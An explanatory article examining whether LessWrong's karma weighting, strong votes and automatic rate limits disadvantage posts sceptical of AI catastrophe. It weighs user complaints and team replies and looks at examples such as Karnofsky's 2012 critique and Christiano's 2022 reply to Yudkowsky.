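# Is LessWrong voting biased against doubts about AI doom? The complaints and the data

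## How does voting on LessWrong work?

LessWrong is an online forum about rationality, by which its users mean ways of reasoning that tend to produce true beliefs and good decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded it in 2009 for readers of the Sequences, several hundred blog posts he had published on the subject. Anyone can read the site, and people with an account can post, comment and vote. By 2015 activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak, and in late 2017 a full-time team relaunched the forum on new software. That team later became Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that depends on donations. It needs about $2 million a year, most of it for LessWrong and related projects, according to Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*.

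The forum welcomes posts on almost any topic, but AI and its dangers are a special focus. Ruby, an administrator and moderator of the site, gives the reasons in two introductions for new users, the *LessWrong FAQ* (2019) and the *New User's Guide to LessWrong* (2023). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, and he started LessWrong partly because he thought better reasoning would help people think about AI. Many of the users his writing attracted concluded years ago that AI would matter enormously to the future of humanity. Lightcone Infrastructure also started the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, and everything they post there automatically appears on LessWrong.

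Ruby describes the team that runs the site as "predominantly motivated by trying to cause powerful AI outcomes to be good". Lightcone worked on the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid and dangerous AI progress, and built the one for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This helps explain why some readers suspect a slant, though it isn't evidence of how readers vote.

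The critics complain that readers vote down sceptical posts for their conclusions, regardless of quality. Sceptical posts here are those that argue against a high risk of AI catastrophe or against a prevailing view on AI safety. Since votes affect how many people see a post and how often its author may write, the critics fear that members will increasingly read what they already believe.

### Votes and their weight

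Every post and comment has a score, its karma, which is the net total of the points that voters have added and taken away. Users have karma too: the sum of the karma on everything they have written. A single click casts an ordinary vote, up or down. Holding the button, or double-tapping on a phone, casts a strong vote. How many points either kind is worth depends on the voter's own karma, on a scale that the user jimrandomh and others set out on the site's page about vote strength:

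| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A strong vote from a user with less than 10 karma is worth one point, the same as an ordinary vote. At 1,000 karma a strong vote is worth six points, and from 100 karma upward each tenfold rise in karma adds three to five points. Ordinary votes vary much less, from one point for a newcomer to two for the most established users. The two-point maximum dates from February 2020, as a commenter on the *LessWrong FAQ* pointed out; an older version of the code allowed three. Comparisons between old and new posts need to account for this change.

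So most of the inequality between voters arises only when someone casts a strong vote. The team set no quota when it introduced strong votes, hoping that good faith and the slight inconvenience of holding down a button would stop people from using them on everything. Two users with the same karma and the same opinion of a post can therefore change its score by very different amounts if one uses strong votes more freely.

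Ruby justifies the scale by saying that users who have earned the community's respect and trust should have more influence than new sign-ups. Users gain voting weight by writing things that existing users upvote. The rules don't distinguish between upvotes given for good reasoning and upvotes given for agreement, so the heavier votes can end up with good reasoners or with people who share existing users' views, depending on which those users reward.

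LessWrong automatically gives each new post or comment an upvote from its own author. The team adjusted this default in *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), under the heading "Default Weak Upvotes" ("weak" meaning ordinary). The automatic vote on a comment is an ordinary one, so a comment with 1 or 2 points may have had no votes from readers.

### What a vote should mean

The official advice is to upvote what you want to see more of and downvote what you want to see less of. Ruby adds that votes should apply to the individual post or comment and never to its author, so nobody should go through a user's history downvoting all of it. The moderators have a hard rule against mass voting in either direction and against voting from second accounts. They can take away a user's voting rights and reverse their past votes. Asking other people to upvote one's own work also breaks the rules.

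"Want to see more of" can be read broadly. A reader who thinks that arguments against AI risk are careless and harmful can downvote them in good conscience and still follow the advice exactly. Ruby clearly intends something narrower. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong* points out that a reader can want more of an interesting argument while disagreeing with it, or find an argument weak even though its conclusion is right.

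A vote can also depend on a comment's current score. A commenter under *LW Update 2018-07-01* gave the example of two comments by new users that both seemed to deserve about 10 points. If one of them stood at 18, this person might strong-downvote it to bring it back to 10 and leave the other alone. The voter in this case thinks the comment is overrated rather than bad, but readers can't tell that from the score.

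In 2022, the LessWrong team added a second kind of vote to all new comment threads to separate approval from agreement. Each comment now has agree and disagree buttons beside the karma buttons. Agreement votes don't change the karma of the comment or its author, and they don't directly affect how visible the comment is. A reader can therefore upvote a well-made argument and also mark it as wrong. Strong votes count for more here too, and soon after the launch a single voter brought one comment's agreement score down to −10.

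Voters may not keep karma and agreement separate. At the launch, one user objected to splitting them. This user said their votes had always reflected how glad they were that a comment existed multiplied by how much they agreed with it, and that this product was the right basis for ranking comments. Another user expected that karma would usually follow agreement anyway.

Posts have no agreement vote. In March 2026, the *New User's Guide to LessWrong* still described agreement voting as "Currently only comments", adding that "the same spirit applies to posts too". The evidence for late 2026 is less direct. In November, the page for *Raemon's Shortform* (Raemon, 2017), a long-running collection of brief notes, showed a karma score in its header but no agreement total. This is consistent with the rule being unchanged but does not settle the point, since an old page could lack a feature that newer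 ones have. A commenter under *The Perils of Popularity*, a user's critique of the site, suggested extending agreement votes to posts.

LessWrong has a disagree button for comments but not for posts. This matters a good deal for the complaint about sceptical posts, because a reader who disagrees with a post can only show it by replying or downvoting.

### What karma does

The front page's list of latest posts is ranked by both karma and recency. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, it uses the same formula as Hacker News, a technology news forum. The formula divides an item's points by a power of its age, so a post needs more and more karma to hold its place as it ages. Early votes have a large effect because a post that gets a few downvotes in its first hours may drop down the list before most readers can judge it.

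Moderators, as well as karma, affect who sees a post. They sort posts into "Frontpage", which readers see by default, and "Personal", which readers have to look for or opt into. A Frontpage post should be of lasting interest, relevant to the site's main concerns, and written to explain rather than persuade. Each week the moderators also feature about three posts and email them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers as of January 2025. They review every new user's first post or comment before it goes live, and reject some before anyone can vote on them. Ruby says they apply "particularly high standards" to newcomers who write about AI.

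Authors with more than 50 karma can moderate the discussion under their own Personal posts, which includes deleting comments and banning users from the thread. Those with more than 2,000 can also do this under their own Frontpage posts. In June 2023 the team began to roll out automatic limits on how often heavily downvoted users may write. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (2023), by the moderator who designed the limits, explains the rules. The numbers below are those of 25 January 2025 and were still on the page in August 2026. "Recent karma" means the net karma on a user's last 20 posts and comments, excluding agreement votes and the user's votes for their own work.

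| What triggers the limit | Posts allowed | Comments allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | 2 per week | 3 per day |
| Total karma −1 or lower | 1 per two weeks | 1 per day |
| Recent karma 1 or lower, total below 2,000 | no added limit | 3 per day |
| Recent karma −1, at least 3 downvoters | no added limit | 1 per hour |
| Recent karma −5, at least 4 downvoters | no added limit | 1 per day |
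| Recent karma −15, at least 4 downvoters | 1 per week | 1 per three days, if total karma is 500 or less |
| Recent karma −30, at least 5 downvoters, total −1 or lower | 1 per two weeks | 1 per week, counting only the past month's karma |
| Latest post at −15, at least 4 downvoters | 1 per week | no added limit |

For posts, the limits tighten to one every four weeks at a recent karma of −60. The designer wrote in a later edit that the escalating limits now apply only to users whose total karma is negative, but the list attaches that condition only to the harsher limits. Cheng announced in *All of Sarah Cheng's Comments + Replies* that the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site with similar software and many of the same readers, had since adopted the same automatic limits.

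The minimum number of downvoters is meant to prevent one angry person, or a small clique, from silencing somebody. It works less well than the designer hoped, because people who write a lot collect a few downvoters even when most readers like their work. The minimum may therefore already be met when a single strong downvote pushes the total past the threshold. A member of the team conceded this in the comments after a user complained of being limited in this way. In another reply, the team estimated that "very few" people were affected, but added that this needed checking. The designer also observed that users generally hesitate to downvote and that most comments get no votes.

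### A worked example

Suppose an author with 20 karma publishes a post. Twelve readers, each with less than 10 karma, upvote it, which adds 12 points. Four established users, with 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 karma, cast strong downvotes, which subtract 6, 8, 9 and 10 points, or 33 in all. Leaving aside the author's automatic vote, the post's score is 12 − 33 = −21.

Readers who hover over the score can see that it comes from sixteen votes, but they can't tell from the score and the vote count that three quarters of the voters approved. The author's total falls from 20 to −1, just low enough to limit the author to one comment a day and one post every two weeks. The twelve newcomers could not have matched their opponents by voting strongly, because a strong vote at their level is still worth one point.

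If the four established users had cast ordinary downvotes, they would have taken away 8 points. The post would stand at +4 and its author at 24, so neither limit on total karma would apply. This would be true even with everyone's opinion of the post unchanged, because the only difference is that the four users would have clicked the downvote button instead of holding it down.

LessWrong weights votes the same way whatever a post argues, and heavy votes can outweigh lighter ones in either direction. The weighting disadvantages sceptical posts in particular only if the users with the most karma, or those most willing to use strong votes, judge such posts more harshly than other readers do.

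## What do users complain of, and how are they answered?

The voting rules treat every post alike, so the complaints are mostly about the people who vote. Critics say that readers downvote sceptical posts for their conclusions and hold sceptics to a higher standard than authors who worry about AI doom. They also say that vote weights and rate limits then entrench the majority, and that dissenters eventually leave. Almost all the evidence on both sides comes from comments in which people describe their own experience or their impression of other users.

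### The 2025 exchange on Nathan Young's shortform

In 2025 Young wrote in *Nathan Young's Shortform*, his page of brief notes, that an article listing his considerations about AI had −1 karma, excluding his own vote. He called this "sort of fine", since he didn't think the article was great or deserved much attention. But he thought a community that wants people to think about AI might not want to penalise those who do. It reminded him of his time as a Christian, when questions were officially welcome but asking why the Bible was true would have got him a stern look and a one-paragraph answer.

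In the discussion that followed, one participant asked what would happen to a genuine critic who listed their considerations transparently, just as the site asks. The participant suggested that if readers think criticism is worth reading only when it convinces them, their biases will probably leave them in an echo chamber.

Another commenter thought this was already happening. They said that more than one excellent critic of AI pessimism had cut back on writing for LessWrong because it was "grueling / unrewarding". They expected the site to keep sliding towards AI doom and away from rationality. Their reasons were that arguments for doom face lower standards than arguments against it, that prominent pessimists can get away with being less polite, and that the site keeps highlighting pessimistic material, such as the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They also listed "network dynamics" without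 elaborating, presumably meaning that people attract others who share their views.

A member of the LessWrong team agreed that the site tends by default towards "evaporative cooling", in which dissenters leave, the remaining group becomes more uniform, and the next dissenter has more reason to go. The team already favours new authors and people with new ideas and perspectives when it chooses posts to feature, the member wrote, but "we don't do a huge amount". The member thought that something more intentional was probably needed and asked for suggestions. They also asked the commenter to send the critics' names privately, to help judge how big the loss was and what had caused it.

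A team member also said that moderators try to treat criticism of AI risk more leniently than other material. They weren't sure whether they were correcting too much or too little for their own bias, and asked users to point out examples. They added that moderation is only a small part of what drives the site's culture. The original critic agreed that the team tries hard, and does so more effectively than most teams would. But the critic thought LessWrong had become the natural meeting place for people who worry about doom, and that "a pretty steep natural slope" leads it further in that direction.

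The team's concession carries some weight, because it comes from people with an interest in defending the site. But nobody in the exchange estimated the size of the tendency they conceded. The critics who had started writing less also stayed anonymous in public, so other readers can't check their reasons. Lenient moderation wouldn't solve the problem Young described, because readers can still downvote posts that moderators allow.

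### Votes on conclusions

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, wrote *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree* before the site had agreement votes. He often felt torn between upvoting a comment, to encourage its author to write more like it, and downvoting it because the argument had an important flaw that might mislead other readers. He thought many people upvote only what they agree with and downvote what they don't, which gives arguments for "people's existing conclusions" a strong advantage and limits some kinds of intellectual diversity. Posts still have only one score, so his worry applies to them as much as it did then.

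A critic on the EA Forum argued that people who disagree about a subject also disagree about which reasoning on it is good. Someone who tries in good faith to downvote only bad reasoning will therefore tend to downvote what they disagree with.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose four fifths of a forum's readers worry about AI catastrophe and one fifth don't. Every reader downvotes 20% of the mediocre posts whose conclusion they share and 40% of those whose conclusion they reject. A mediocre post expressing worry then gets downvotes from 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24% of its readers. A sceptical post of the same quality gets them from 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%. The sceptical post does worse only because more readers reject its conclusion, even though both camps are equally biased and everyone may sincerely believe they are judging quality.

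The usual answer to an author who complains is that the post was weak. *Visionary arrogance and a criticism of LessWrong voting* (2025), a user's complaint about the treatment of contrarian posts in general rather than posts about AI, drew this answer at some length. Its author described spending hours on a post and getting only a couple of unexplained downvotes, after which the site seemed to show the post to far fewer people. The author proposed that anyone who downvotes a post should have to give a reason, either with one of the site's reaction icons or in a note of at least 30 characters, and that other readers could vote on the reason. Within a day the complaint itself had a score of −15 from ten votes, and it later reached −17 from twelve.

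One commenter replied that good logic doesn't entitle a post to attention, and that readers also downvote posts that are irrelevant, elementary or badly written, or that ignore earlier work. This commenter had needed to read the complaint twice, partly because it discussed "my recommendation" before explaining what it was. The author agreed and moved the explanation to the top. Another argument was that readers don't care how much effort a post took, just as shoppers at a food market don't care whether a dish took seven minutes or seven hours. The author answered that nobody had to buy the dish, but that people should say what was wrong with it before telling the whole market it was bad.

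The author has a point about feedback, but the post's score is poor evidence of bias. The author predicted downvotes, treated them as confirmation, and said upvotes would change their mind. But a confusing post would have scored just as low on a forum with no prejudice against contrarians.

The same ambiguity came up in a 2023 dispute over commenting restrictions. The user omnizoid had objected to the restrictions after readers downvoted posts that contradicted views long dominant on LessWrong. One commenter said the posts might have been downvoted because they were controversial or because they were bad, and that people seemed to choose the explanation based on whether they liked the posts. The commenter recommended staying agnostic. A moderator disagreed, saying that people can do better than total agnosticism about whether an argument is productive and whether the site should have more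 like it.

Another commenter wrote that complaining of censorship on LessWrong was like walking into a Mormon congregation and arguing with the bishops that Joseph Smith was a fraud. Someone pointed out in reply that for a while the post with the highest karma was one in which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explained where he thought Yudkowsky was wrong. That is a fair answer to the claim that users can't contradict Yudkowsky, but a weaker one to the complaint about sceptical posts, since Christiano himself works on reducing the risk from AI.

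The moderator was right that people can sometimes tell a bad argument from an unpopular one. But checking whether the voters did so requires a judgement of quality from other people who don't share the voters' conclusions.

### Higher standards for sceptics

Readers could care about quality and still set the bar in different places. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* contains something close to an official admission that they do, in a grid that *Visionary arrogance and a criticism of LessWrong voting* reproduces. The grid sorts posts and comments by quality and by whether they agree with the site's consensus:

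| | Low quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Consensus** | Usually somewhat upvoted, heavily if funny or moving | Usually well upvoted |
| **Contrarian** | Usually somewhat downvoted, heavily if rude | Usually heavily upvoted |

The left-hand column shows the double standard that critics complain of, in which a weak contribution tends to gain karma if it agrees with the consensus and lose karma if it doesn't. In the right-hand column, a strong contrarian contribution does better than a strong conventional one. Whether contrarians lose out overall would depend on how much of their writing is good. If the grid is right, a comparison of average scores could also show no difference between the two groups, because the bonus for strong contrarian posts had offset the penalty on weak ones.

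The grid is an impression, and it covers contrarian views on every subject, so it doesn't show how readers treat sceptical posts about AI. It also depends on whether readers can recognise a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd may put a strong post in the low-quality column, and would then see every downvote as deserved.

Critics may face a higher standard in replies as well as in votes. The user titotal criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, for leaving too much freedom in choosing which curve to fit to the data. One commenter argued that a critic shouldn't have to write a rival scenario to make a point like this, because that means predicting far more than the criticism needs. The commenter thought Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had asked for something like this in a reply. They found the request understandable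 but unwelcome, because expecting a rival scenario from every critic would discourage too much criticism.

The same commenter granted that building a good model is harder than finding fault with one, and so is better evidence of understanding the subject. The demand need not be a bias against sceptics as such, since people could just as easily make it of someone who attacked an optimistic forecast. On LessWrong it probably falls mainly on sceptics, because the best-known forecasts there are alarming.

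Users also complain about low standards for AI posts in general, which could benefit sceptical posts as well as pessimistic ones. In a 2023 thread about how people felt about LessWrong, one user wrote that it was "far too easy" to get high karma with a post about AI, even if the post wasn't very good, and that the same was true on the AI Alignment Forum. Another user in the thread came closer to alleging bias, describing the voters' average taste as confused and leaning towards "dumbed down MIRI views" (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

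### Weights and rate limits

Critics say the rules can turn a majority's preferences into lasting power, because a newcomer whose views established users dislike may be rate-limited before persuading anyone.

The EA Forum took its vote weights from LessWrong, and its users have debated whether voting power should rise with karma. One supporter wrote that the weights help make moderation sustainable. This person agreed with the result most of the time when a post had a score below zero, and considered karma an imperfect but very helpful measure. The moderation argument is reasonable, since established users presumably deal with a lot of poor material that moderators would otherwise have to handle. The supporter's agreement with past downvotes is weaker evidence, because someone who shares the majority's outlook would probably agree with most of them whether voters were responding to quality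 or to stance.

The automatic system also can't hold anyone above 500 karma to fewer than one comment a day. This protects sceptics who earned their karma on other subjects from the harshest limits after a run of unpopular comments about AI, but not those who join in order to argue about AI. One commenter pointed out that limits are also a nuisance for the people arguing with a limited user, since a dispute with someone who may reply only once a day can go on indefinitely.

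In a discussion of authors' power to ban commenters from their posts, Habryka wrote that a karma threshold might be a better tool than a ban, but that the current system was "not robust enough for that", partly because people can still collect a lot of karma by leaving many bad comments. He was worried about users whose karma is too high, not too low as the critics are, so his remark is less awkward for the team than it looks, even though the automatic rate limits already rely on karma thresholds. Karma could be too high for some people who leave many bad comments and still do a tolerable job of identifying people whom readers want to hear less from.

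Another moderator later summarised the team's opinions. Most members approve of giving users with more karma stronger votes, and think that users generally vote properly, though perhaps without much skill. They also think the system sometimes fails in practice. The moderator said that Habryka strongly wants people to downvote more.

More downvoting could help sceptics, because one hostile strong vote would matter less to the final score if more people voted. But it could hurt them if the extra downvotes followed readers' opinions, as in the calculation above, because the majority's advantage would grow.

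### Critics who leave

Several respondents in the 2023 thread described feeling discouraged. One mostly felt bad about LessWrong, slightly dreaded logging on and thought the community had a lot of groupthink, although this had perhaps improved over the previous year or two. The respondent was also somewhat afraid to post the complaint, in case it used up goodwill with the moderators, and stressed that most of the problem lay with the community.

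A second respondent used to post strange ideas on LessWrong as soon as they came to mind, but had stopped because they expected a depressing reception. Over the years, fewer replies had built on the ideas and more had amounted to "we don't want you to say that". The respondent thought that every community turns its radical ideas into dogma as it ages, but said their own writing might also have changed. They were also posting less because they hoped to reach a larger audience with videos. Even the respondent would have trouble saying how much voting contributed to the decline.

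Many people in the thread also praised LessWrong. One called it their favourite website, and another challenged anybody to name a better alternative. The thread is a poor guide to the balance of opinion among users, because respondents chose to answer and most people who had already left the site would not have seen it.

One respondent who disliked the groupthink valued people who speak up against it, and gave Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, as an example. Turner now writes on his profile, "I don't use LessWrong much anymore", and directs readers to his own website, though he was still commenting in 2026. He fits the critics' description of someone who has cut back, but he gives no reason on his profile, whether voting or anything else.

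Some dissent never reaches the site. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and a reader later mentioned having written down their disagreements with it privately. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky asked. He wondered whether people had been afraid of how others would react until Christiano disagreed in public. He suspected that pessimists had been afraid to speak too, because the tone of discussion about AI safety changed so quickly once he said openly that everybody was going to die. Another user told him he had a blind spot about his own position, and that a long, angry post by somebody so respected affects what others feel able to say. If that user is right, some of the pressure on sceptics comes from the standing of particular people, and changing the voting rules would not remove it.

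Even mild disapproval can put writers off. After LessWrong began to notify users of changes in their karma, a member of the team said that a single day at −2 had more emotional force than many days in a row at +20 or +30. This made some of the team more reluctant to downvote older comments. An author who gets a few more downvotes than others might therefore find the site unrewarding long before any rate limit applies.

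Authors may also leave for ordinary reasons. A respondent in 2023 suggested that good writers prefer their own sites or Twitter, where they can find more readers and earn money. This would draw away concerned authors as well as sceptical ones. To show evaporative cooling, someone would have to find that sceptics leave at a higher rate than concerned authors of similar standing, and that they do so because their posts are poorly received.

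### Agreement votes on posts

The most popular remedy is to give posts the agreement vote that comments already have. It came up on Young's page well before his complaint about AI, when he compared two of his own articles and was disappointed that the one he considered much closer to reality had earned a lot less karma. A commenter replied that the successful one was easy to read and appealed to a popular belief among rationalists, roughly "boo journalists". The commenter saw this as an argument for separate votes on posts. Someone else thought the successful article was better because it made its usefulness clear.

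In the 2025 exchange, a commenter asked whether the team had ever tried disagree votes on posts, which users had requested many times. The commenter argued that people were "predictably" downvoting posts they disagreed with because they had no other button to press. The commenter also suggested letting readers vote anonymously on particular passages, and requiring every voter to select a passage to explain their vote.

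The team member who answered rejected making voters explain their votes. They thought people already downvote too little, and that requiring explanations only for downvotes would discourage downvoting further. They estimated that requiring explanations for every vote would add more than ten times the present friction, and thought votes would then stop being a useful signal. They also said that anonymous reactions to passages would complicate an already very complicated system.

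The team member was less certain about agreement votes for posts, but thought they would be "pretty bad". An agreement vote applies to a whole text as if it were a single statement that is either true or false. This usually works for a short comment, but a post tends to make many claims, and a reader may accept the evidence while rejecting the conclusion. A total of +12 or −12 wouldn't show which part people were voting on.

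Supporters replied that readers already reduce posts to a single judgement. One argued that it is human nature to boil down one's feelings about a post to "yay" or "boo" and to want to announce the result, which people now do with their karma votes. An agreement vote would let them announce it separately, leaving karma to record whether readers are glad that the post exists. This supporter said the tally might be "kinda dumb and meaningless", but thought it worthwhile if it stopped people with minority opinions from being pushed into negative karma and off the site.

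The team member doubted that the agreement score would mean anything, while supporters cared mainly about its effect on the karma score beside it. Even a meaningless agreement score could be useful if readers used it for votes that would otherwise count against the author.

There are reasons to expect only a modest effect from a separate agreement vote. One respondent in 2023 liked having the two votes on comments but was frustrated that people didn't always keep value and agreement apart. A commenter under *The Perils of Popularity* thought a second vote helps a little but isn't enough on bitter subjects where many users have a stake, and drew a comparison with judges, who are supposed to withdraw from certain cases. An EA Forum user who welcomed agreement votes on posts still defended downvoting a well-written post if one wants fewer like it.

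The EA Forum has since introduced them. A participant in the 2025 exchange mentioned this but didn't spend enough time there to judge the results. LessWrong could learn more by running its own trial, adding the button to a random half of new posts and checking whether sceptical posts gained karma relative to those expressing concern.

### Questions that a forum treats as settled

The replies so far are all based on the assumption that readers should vote on quality. Another defence is that readers may reasonably downvote some posts for the views they express. To make progress on a problem, people have to take some things for granted, which they can't do if every newcomer reopens the argument. A forum for evolutionary biologists would get little done if its members had to debate creationism every week. Similarly, people trying to make AI safe may want to discuss how to do it without first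 having to prove again that AI could be dangerous.

The basis for this view is *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, an essay Yudkowsky wrote in LessWrong's first year. He compared an online community to a garden and described how it declines. A fool joins, and the regulars feel obliged to correct him, so he comes to dominate the conversation. The discussion becomes less enjoyable and attracts fewer good newcomers. When a second fool joins and the two start talking to each other, the members with the highest standards and the best alternatives leave. This is also evaporative cooling, but the people who leave are the ones the community most wants to keep. Yudkowsky wanted users to downvote more readily to prevent this decline.

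In the 2023 dispute, the commenter who had argued for agnosticism suspected that the moderators saw debates between claim and counter-claim as harmful on average, and so as something to discourage. A moderator called this description of their opinion "totally false". Someone else said that if users can tell which arguments are worth having, moderators have less need to intervene. The moderators' side replied that users mostly can tell, but still find it hard to stay out of unproductive arguments, "and the site gets worse".

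That reply identifies a real problem, and the same discussion contained an example. A user dismissed the fear of AI as a science-fiction fantasy about malevolent machines, arguing that an AI trained on human writing would learn about empathy. Somebody had to explain that most people who worry about AI fear that it will be indifferent to humans as it pursues its own goals, not that it will be malicious. Regular users have presumably given this explanation many times, so a reader who downvotes another post for making the same mistake isn't necessarily punishing scepticism.

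But this defence justifies impatience only with arguments that users have already answered. A new argument for the same conclusion would still deserve a hearing. The defence also applies only to settled questions, and the popularity of Christiano's post suggests that even the site's leading figures disagree about a good deal. Anyone who uses the defence also concedes that votes don't reflect quality alone, at least for the posts in question, because they are arguing that the conclusion was right to count against the author.

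*Visionary arrogance and a criticism of LessWrong voting* quotes the site's description of itself as founded for "perfecting the art of human rationality". That commitment to a way of thinking fits poorly with protecting any particular conclusion from challenge. But the team's stated aims also include making powerful AI turn out well, and the danger of AI is a natural starting point for that work.

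A site with both aims could keep room for research without using votes. Moderators could send a repeated argument to a page that answers it. This would save the regulars as much time as a downvote does, without lowering the author's karma or bringing them closer to a rate limit.

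## What do single posts and informal polls show?

Both sides argue from examples. Defenders of LessWrong point to critical posts that earned some of the highest scores in the site's history, and its critics point to posts that readers voted below zero. One example can refute a sweeping claim, such as that nobody who criticises Yudkowsky can do well on LessWrong, but it is much weaker evidence about whether readers usually mark sceptical posts down for their conclusions.

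### Critical posts that did well

The oldest well-known example is from May 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, had no plans to recommend the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. He thought the institute's argument for its work was wrong and poorly made, and that accepting it would increase the risk of an AI catastrophe. He also saw several signs that the institute was ineffective, and suspected that donors would do more for its mission by withholding their money.

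One of his objections was that the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the decision to the driver. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought that a very intelligent AI could run as a tool and would be much safer that way, whereas the institute was focused on giving an agent the right goals.

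*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page. In the comments, Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, noted that it had overtaken everything he and Yudkowsky had written. He said he would now laugh harder than ever at people who called LessWrong an "Eliezer-cult that suppresses dissent".

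The score is good evidence against that charge. It is weaker evidence about how voters treat doubts about AI doom, because Karnofsky didn't express many. He called reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) a fairly promising area for philanthropy. He also put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the institute built a superintelligent AI that it believed to be safe. A reader terrified of AI could have agreed with all of this. The post is sceptical only in that it attacks a prevailing view about how to make AI safe.

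Readers who worried about how the institute's leadership would take an upvote could also see that the leadership approved of the post. At the top, Karnofsky quoted Muehlhauser, who had reviewed a draft and said the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not answered in clear writing. An editor of the site commented that they had upvoted the post as soon as they saw it and had been planning to promote it.

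### Would an unknown critic have got the same hearing?

One commenter in 2012 thought Muehlhauser was celebrating too soon. The commenter argued that other users had made similar criticisms before but lacked Karnofsky's standing, so their posts stayed in Discussion, the less prominent of the site's two sections, where people almost ignored them. The commenter claimed only that LessWrong's tolerance of dissent had irrational limits, and that bias works more through double standards than through outright discrimination.

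The thread offers some support for this. Wei Dai, a long-standing user whom Karnofsky quoted in his post, wrote that others on LessWrong had already made many of the same criticisms, and that the safety of tool-like AI had come up repeatedly. Another user suspected that most readers saw the post as a great summary of what they already thought. If so, some of its upvotes were for opinions that were common on the site but that few people had stated so well.

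The objection also has a weakness, because Karnofsky's post differed from the earlier criticism in more than its author's fame. It was long, careful and polite, and commenters praised it for these qualities. A reader who had never heard of him might still have preferred it to scattered short comments on the same points.

The objector's evidence was poor. They complained that the editors had failed to promote a dissenting comment with 37 points and almost 800 responses, but other users pointed out that editors couldn't promote comments and that this one had only 32 replies. The figure of almost 800 was for the post it appeared under. The objector admitted the mistake and asked whether people would have been so harsh if they had agreed with the message.

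Someone else in the discussion offered a better comparison. This user had often criticised ideas popular on the site, including the likelihood of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI rapidly improves itself, and had gained karma for it. They believed that when people blame downvotes on their unpopular opinions, the cause is more often bad arguments or rudeness. But they had also noticed two comments that they judged about equal in argument and rudeness, one at +10 and the other at −7. They took this as a sign that readers forgive rudeness more easily when they agree with the rest of the comment. They thought such cases were uncommon, but perhaps becoming more common.

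Comparing the scores of two similar comments is more informative than citing one low score, because the comparison is meant to hold quality constant. But it is still a single pair, and the person who chose it for its striking gap also judged the two comments equally good.

A reader in the same thread suggested a way to rule out the effect of reputation. An academic had complained that LessWrong users quickly downvoted his comments until they were nearly hidden, and connected this with an old quarrel with Yudkowsky on a mailing list. The reader advised him to post his technical criticism under a pseudonym, without hinting at who he was. If the anonymous comments had scored better, his history with the community would have been a likely cause of his low scores. If they had scored just as badly, the argument itself would have been the more likely cause, though it would still have been hard to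 tell whether voters disliked its conclusion or its quality.

A respected author could also post a sceptical argument under an unknown name, to test whether a critic needs Karnofsky's sort of standing to get a hearing. One commenter had another test in mind, in which Yudkowsky and another established user would dismiss a critical post and the rest of the community would persuade them that they were wrong. Karnofsky's post could not provide that test because its targets welcomed it.

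### Christiano's reply and the bet on timelines

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which defenders cite, had 777 points and 205 comments in a listing of alignment posts made about six months after it appeared. The next post in the same part of the listing had 310 points and argued that the easiest path to very powerful AI would probably end in an AI takeover. The listing could also show scores with the votes reweighted, so the post's score on LessWrong may not be exactly 777.

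Christiano wrote partly in response to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, but he began with their points of agreement. The first was that powerful AI systems have "a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". He added that catastrophically risky systems could plausibly exist soon. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for LessWrong's review of 2022 posts, places the dispute within the community that works on existential risk from AI, so the high score is weak evidence of how readers treat people outside that community.

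Christiano's standing matters here as much as Karnofsky's did. One user told Yudkowsky that many people took his pessimistic writing to mean they should keep quiet even if they thought they had a solution. The user thought this might apply to everybody "except recurring characters like Paul Christiano".

The bet matches the complaint more closely. In 2022 someone posted a warning that there was more than a 30% chance of AI reaching extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu called this strongly overstated and offered to bet against people who expected such rapid progress, and two people accepted. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.)

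A user later cited the offer as evidence against the claim that people get further on LessWrong by promoting worries about AI than by dismissing them. According to this user, the post had more than three times the karma of any other published that day. That is an impressive result for two authors who thought the forum was too alarmed, but they were disputing when dangerous AI would arrive. Someone can expect it late and still expect it to be catastrophic.

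Comparing the offer with the day's other posts is also unreliable. One commenter complained that the moderators had put the offer on the front page but not the warning it answered. This gave the offer more readers and might have made it look more popular than it was. Offering a bet probably helped too, since LessWrong readers tend to admire people who back their opinions with money. The same case for slower progress could have done worse without one.

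Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December of that year. Barnett had already decided by November 2022 that he would probably lose. He changed his mind because of the evidence on AI progress, not because of the votes. A post's score doesn't show whether its argument is right.

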